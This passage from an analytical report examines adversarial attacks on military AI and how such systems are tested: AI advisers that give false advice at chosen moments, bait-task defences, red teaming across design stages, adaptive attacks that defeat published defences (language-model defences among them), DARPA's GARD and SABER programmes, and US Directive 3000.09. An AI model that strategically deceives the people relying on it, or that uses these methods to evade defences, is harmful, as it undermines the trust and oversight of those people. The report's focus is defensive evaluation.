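Scores fell by more than chance would plausibly explain when a neural network trained on earlier games predicted trust (13 teams, p < 0.01). When a simpler psychological model predicted it, the fall could easily have been chance (12 teams, p = 0.12). The teams gradually gave the adviser's answers fewer points, but much of the loss in scores had already happened by then. They did not learn to give more weight to their best player.

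This is fairly good evidence that an adviser that is usually right can do harm by giving false advice at carefully chosen moments. It is weaker evidence of how much harm, because none of the 25 teams kept an honest adviser for all 25 rounds, so fatigue or harder questions may explain some of the fall. Musaffar and colleagues thought the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, since it needs quick and reliable feedback about who was right. But slow feedback would also handicap the team, because a crew that learns only weeks later whether it hit the right target has little chance to notice that its adviser is misleading it.

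*Position* (2025), a paper on human-AI decision-making, suggests that such attacks are self-limiting, because people stop relying on a system that makes visible mistakes. This protection works only if the crew can see the mistakes and tolerate several of them. A single mistake in an air-defence battery could cause a fratricide, whereas one in a trivia game loses only a few points.

Using language models instead of people did not solve the problem. The researchers gave several models from late 2024 and early 2025 the records and conversations from the same games and asked them to divide the points. The models did about as well as the students, and the attacks lowered all their scores significantly. The scores of two models that reason step by step fell the most, partly because they had been the highest before the attack.

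Wan and colleagues tested bait tasks in a simulation where even the human analyst was a program. They assumed that an attempt to compromise a team member would succeed 30% of the time against a ground vehicle, 10% against the AI agent and 5% against the analyst. At the highest rate of attack, the team's success rate in the detailed results was about 70% with bait tasks, midway between the paper's two summary figures, and below 10% with no defences.

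A further test is more informative because it separates the defences. The researchers reduced the rate of attack to 40% of the maximum but made the team members much easier to compromise:

| Defences | Missions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 10% |
| Replacing or repairing members who lose the command centre's trust | About 20% |
| The same, with shared information and an AI agent that asks the analyst when unsure | About 60% |
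| The same, with bait tasks | Over 80% |

Ordinary cooperation made a bigger difference than the bait tasks. The full set of defences cost about 50% more than having none, which seems cheap if the success rates are realistic. Those rates depend heavily on the assumptions that the analyst is the hardest member to compromise and that the command centre is safe from attack. The simulation also leaves out any tendency for the analyst to trust the AI agent too much.

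## Red teaming, testing and approval before use

The success rates in Wan and colleagues' simulation depended on assumptions about what an attacker could do. A red team tests such assumptions by attacking the design. The Defense Science Board wanted red teams to work on a system from the first concept until it was in use, because it thought attacks on hidden weaknesses could lead to high-regret outcomes.

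### Attacking a design at every stage

Early red teaming takes little work because nobody has built anything yet. If designers propose a drone that flies home whenever it loses its link, a red team with a map and a simple simulation can show that one jammer would end the mission. The designers then only have to change a document. Fixing the same flaw after an army has bought 1,000 of the drones takes new software, new tests and new training for every crew. The Board expected early red teaming to lead designers to drop some concepts and strengthen others.

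As the design matures, the simulation should become more detailed, and the red team should attack again each time. The examples below illustrate the Board's outline:

| Stage | What the red team attacks | What it might find | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A simple simulation of the mission | A default action that one jammer can exploit | Faults in parts that nobody has designed yet |
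| Development | A detailed simulation and early hardware | One false signal that corrupts two supposedly separate checks | How tired or hurried people will respond |
| Trials with operators | Simulators with people in or on the loop | Operators who stop checking requests when decoys arrive in large numbers | Physical effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Operational testing | The real machine on a range | A link that is easier to jam behind hills | Attacks that the team has not thought of or cannot carry out safely |
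| Use | The machine in service, with its updates | Flaws that an update has introduced | Methods that the opponent is holding back |

The Board wanted red teams to know the system and its mission well, and to stay close to the programme while thinking independently. This is difficult because people who have worked beside the designers for years may come to share their assumptions, while newcomers may spend weeks on attacks that could never work. A programme could reasonably keep a few members throughout and bring in new attackers before each major decision. The Board also noted that red-teaming expertise is scattered among programmes that often keep secrets from one another, and suggested a community in which red teams could share methods without sharing those secrets.

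Simulation is necessary because no one can physically test every input an autonomous system might receive. The Board proposed simulating thousands of cases and then testing the real machine in the most extreme ones, to see whether it behaves as the simulation predicted. If a drone stops in 40 m in the simulation but 55 m on the test range, the simulated results on how well it stays inside a boundary are wrong too.

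Simulated attacks need the same check. A red team that relied on the RAND study's digital patches would have greatly overstated the danger, because the printed patches worked only at low altitude. A simulation can also understate the danger, for instance by leaving out the reflections that weaken a radio link in a city.

The Board found that some defence programmes stopped updating their models as the design changed. It recommended a consistent family of models for every stage, which makes results easier to compare. But anything the models leave out will be missing at every stage, so red teams should probably have some models of their own. The Board also warned that test data must not reach an adversary. A list of the conditions in which a system fails would save an opponent most of the work of finding them.

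### Weaknesses that appear after deployment

The Board concluded that the many new points of attack in autonomous systems would "not all be discovered prior to deployment", because the technology was advancing quickly, the systems depend heavily on software, and their functions may change in service.

Suppose a design starts with 100 weaknesses, and each of four rounds of red teaming finds half of those that remain. About six will reach the field, and an opponent may need only one. The real number is likely to be higher, because the weaknesses that survive the first round tend to be harder to find. Updates also add weaknesses. If each update introduces four and testers catch half, two more enter service every time.

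Software that learns is even harder to test, because its behaviour changes after the test. The Board thought nobody could test such software exhaustively. It wanted testing to continue throughout the system's life, with a way to return to an earlier version if the new one behaved badly. It suggested developing the methods on logistics software first, since experts can easily judge whether a supply plan is good. This is a sensible place to start, but good results there would be weak evidence about a weapon that an opponent is trying to mis-train.

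Several machines that receive similar signals may act together in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal, and an opponent might provoke this deliberately. The Board called for research on how to test for this behavior.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A test that repeats the same attacks becomes less informative as developers repair the weaknesses it reveals. Suppose an opponent has 1,000 possible methods of attack, of which 400 work against a new drone. The testers choose 100 at random and find that 40 succeed. The developers repair those 40 weaknesses, and the drone then resists all 100 attacks in the test.

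If each repair stops only the method that prompted it, 360 of the 900 untested methods still work. An opponent who tries five of them at random has a 92% chance of finding one that succeeds. If the repairs also stopped half of those 360, the chance would still be 67%. To detect these remaining weaknesses, testers have to choose new methods after the repair, preferably with full knowledge of what the developers changed. The Go researchers did this when they trained new adversaries against each defended program.

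A defence can also obstruct the test without doing much to stop an opponent. For example, an image classifier might round every pixel value before processing the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference, so the gradient used in the standard attack doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. The attack fails, and the model looks robust. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were not there, and the resulting image will often still fool the model.

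*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes ways around all 13 of the published defences it examined. The developers of those defences had also tried to adapt their test attacks to the defence, so knowing to do this is evidently not enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for language models. Adaptive attacks defeated 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. One likely reason for the difference is that developers have less incentive than outsiders to break their own work.

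Fixed tests are still useful for comparing two systems and for checking that an update has not brought back an old fault. Results from adaptive tests are harder to compare because they depend on the red team's skill. Red teams could make comparison easier by reporting how much effort they spent. A system that resists experts for 500 hours is probably safer than one that resists them for five, but either could still have a weakness that another team would find.

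### GARD and SABER

DARPA has paid for both kinds of testing. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began around 2020, developed defences for trained models and released tools that other researchers could use to attack them. One of these tools, Armory, runs the same attacks repeatedly under controlled conditions so that researchers can compare defences.

The programme also produced APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The patches targeted three object-detection models. Braunegg and colleagues (2020), who assembled APRICOT, found the patches hard to keep effective in uncontrolled surroundings, which fits the RAND result. Some still caused the intended false detection, occasionally even in a model they were not designed against.

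APRICOT is useful because its photographs show patches in real lighting and at real distances and angles. But the set of photographs is fixed, and the patches were designed for three particular models, so a new defence that handles every photograph may still fail against a patch designed to defeat that defence.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA announced in 2025, is closer to what the Defense Science Board had recommended. It aims to build a red team that can assess AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under operational conditions, combining attacks on the models with physical, cyber and electronic warfare. This should reveal weaknesses that image tests cannot, such as recognition software that is easier to fool when a drone's link is jammed. DARPA does not seem to have published success rates from SABER. Secrecy would be understandable,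 because the results could help an opponent, but without them outsiders cannot tell how well the vehicles resisted.

### What American policy requires of tests

The United States already required tests against an opponent by the time of the Board's 2016 study. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside human error and faulty code. It required testing to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

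The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier text. It kept the list but changed the standard, so testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

"Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic standard than "ensure", because no finite number of tests can guarantee success against an opponent who adapts. But the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient, and leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Under Secretary for research and engineering.

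The words "realistic and practicable" in effect define A, the set of the opponent's possible actions in the formula for contested risk. They sensibly exclude countermeasures that no opponent could carry out, but they could also lead testers to exclude ones that merely seem silly. For example, a test planner might well have left out the cardboard box before DARPA's trial with the Marines.

The 2023 text also allows for faults that appear later. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause a failure. Fast reprogramming helps against an opponent who changes tactics every few weeks, but it leaves less time to test each change.

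The department also changed its rule on lost links. The 2012 text required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not choose new targets by itself when communications failed. The 2023 text has no such clause, but a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if no mode is intended to make it autonomous. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed would therefore count as an autonomous weapon and normally need senior approval.

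### Who approves weapons, and which are exempt

Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon twice under the 2023 directive, unless it is exempt:

| Decision | Officials who must approve | What they check about opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
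| Before fielding | Under Secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The assessment of how it performed under those conditions |

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Countermeasures are included because an opponent can make a weapon less safe without anyone altering it. But the rule applies to modified weapons, so it is less clear what happens when only the opponent has changed. The monitoring rules may then lead to more testing, but they do not by themselves require new approval.

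The exemptions from senior review are broad:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by targeting equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

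These weapons still need testing against an adaptive opponent, but they do not need approval from the three senior officials. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. An unarmed reconnaissance drone can still contribute to an unintended engagement if its software labels a friendly vehicle as hostile and artillery then fires on that vehicle.

A battery like Patriot, with a crew supervising its automatic mode, would probably fit the second exemption if the department proposed it today. Yet Patriot's shootdowns in 2003 are among the best-documented fratricides involving automation. The senior review takes place long before any attack, so the need for speed during an attack does not by itself justify the exemption. A better argument is that armed forces have used such defences for decades and that a crew can intervene, but the 2003 shootdowns weaken it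 because the crews did not recognise the mistakes in time.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The newer waiver clause omits that exclusion, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. The general duty to test still applies under a waiver.

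Critics disagree about whether the directive is too weak or too confusing. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons programmes, but no major new limits. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described an army colonel developing counter-drone technology who wrongly thought the policy forbade uses that were exempt from senior review.

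It is difficult to judge how well the reviews work. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. NSPM-11 also called for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, so the order to update the directive did not necessarily mean weaker tests.

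The deadline was 3 September 2026. No updated directive seems to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the clause on adaptive adversaries has survived. The department may have missed the deadline or made changes without publishing them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing the changes.

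Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions need an update because people do not agree on what an "autonomous weapon" is. This directly affects testing. Under the 2023 text, a drone sent after a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous. The same recognition software could need senior review in the second drone but not in the first. The distinction is defensible because the second drone can make mistakes over a wider area, but an opponent might fool both with the same decoy.

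A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and how the department was balancing speed against the danger that an enemy would manipulate weapons to cause such incidents. He also asked about protection for civilians in countries that host American forces, what allies had been told, and whether the department had staff to study and reduce civilian harm.

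Gallego also asked whether opponents might cause such incidents to drive American forces out of an allied country. A host government might close a base or its airspace after an American weapon killed its citizens, even if an opponent had caused the mistake. The political crisis in Latvia after a stray drone hit an oil storage facility makes this plausible, though nobody has shown that an opponent planned the strike. A tester who counted only the immediate deaths would underestimate what the opponent could gain. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

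### The case for fielding sooner

Slow approval can also cause deaths. Excalibur lost most of its reported effectiveness in Ukraine within six weeks, so a weapon that spends two years in testing may enter service against countermeasures that its testers never saw. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth similarly argued in September 2026 that Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars. The revised targeting doctrine gives another reason for speed, which is that the pace of future warfare and opponents' own AI might require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions.

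The Defense Science Board had also wanted faster fielding. For some projects, it proposed making the time from concept to first use the main measure of performance. This is in tension with its call for red teaming at every stage, because a manager judged mainly on speed has a reason to cut the last round.

A simple comparison shows when more testing is worthwhile:

Expected benefit of testing = chance of a serious flaw × chance that the test finds it × harm prevented

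Suppose a weapon that shoots down drones would save one life a week, and another test would delay it by ten weeks, which would lose ten lives. If there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw, the test would find it half the time, and the flaw would otherwise kill 60 people, the test would save 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 lives on average. That is fewer than the delay would lose, so fielding the weapon immediately is better. If an opponent could trigger the flaw in a whole fleet and kill 300 people, the test would save 30 lives on average, and waiting would be better.

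Limited use can be a compromise. If both effects are proportional to the number of weapons, putting a tenth of them into service during the ten weeks would save about one life, and the flaw could kill about 30 people instead of 300. But the first use would show the opponent what the weapon can do.

The Pentagon has adopted part of this reasoning for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Officials must give interim approval when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and should finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. They must also reuse relevant test results from elsewhere in the government.

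Reusing test results avoids much needless testing and is probably safe for facts such as whether a launcher catches fire. It is less safe for resistance to jamming, because a result from March may be worthless in September if the opponent has changed frequency. The memorandum forbids a second safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials would be wise to treat a new enemy countermeasure as such a change.

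Hegseth's larger project, an Autonomous Warfare Command, would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the command's organisers wrote in an October letter that systems would be expanded or cut based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat.

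Combat provides the most realistic opponent, and trials there should quickly eliminate weapons that work only on a test range. However, an opponent who finds a flaw in a new drone has a reason not to exploit it while there are only 50 of them. He can let the drone do well until the United States has bought 50,000, then exploit the flaw in all of them. Choosing weapons by their combat results would miss such a flaw, but a red team rewarded for finding flaws early might catch it. The 2023 directive treats operational use of a prototype as fielding, so under that text an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must have it before a combat trial.

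### Fewer independent testers

Independent testers matter more when weapons are fielded faster, but the Pentagon has fewer of them. Under the 2023 directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation evaluates whether the weapons the office oversees have passed realistic tests, including against possible enemy action. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94. He argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

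The services also test their own weapons, so the cut does not mean half the tests will disappear. But a service that has already paid for a weapon and wants to use it has less reason to look hard for faults. Many drones also cost too little to count as major programmes, so the office approves their test plans only if someone places them under its oversight.

Other official standards are less specific about opponents. Britain's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, implements five ethical principles. One requires systems to be reliable and secure, with regular retesting as they learn or enter new contexts. A new enemy tactic could reasonably count as a new context, but the people applying the principle must decide whether it does. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy,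 which the United States launched in 2023, calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life but does not specifically require tests against an adaptive opponent.

Monitoring after deployment appears to be weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.
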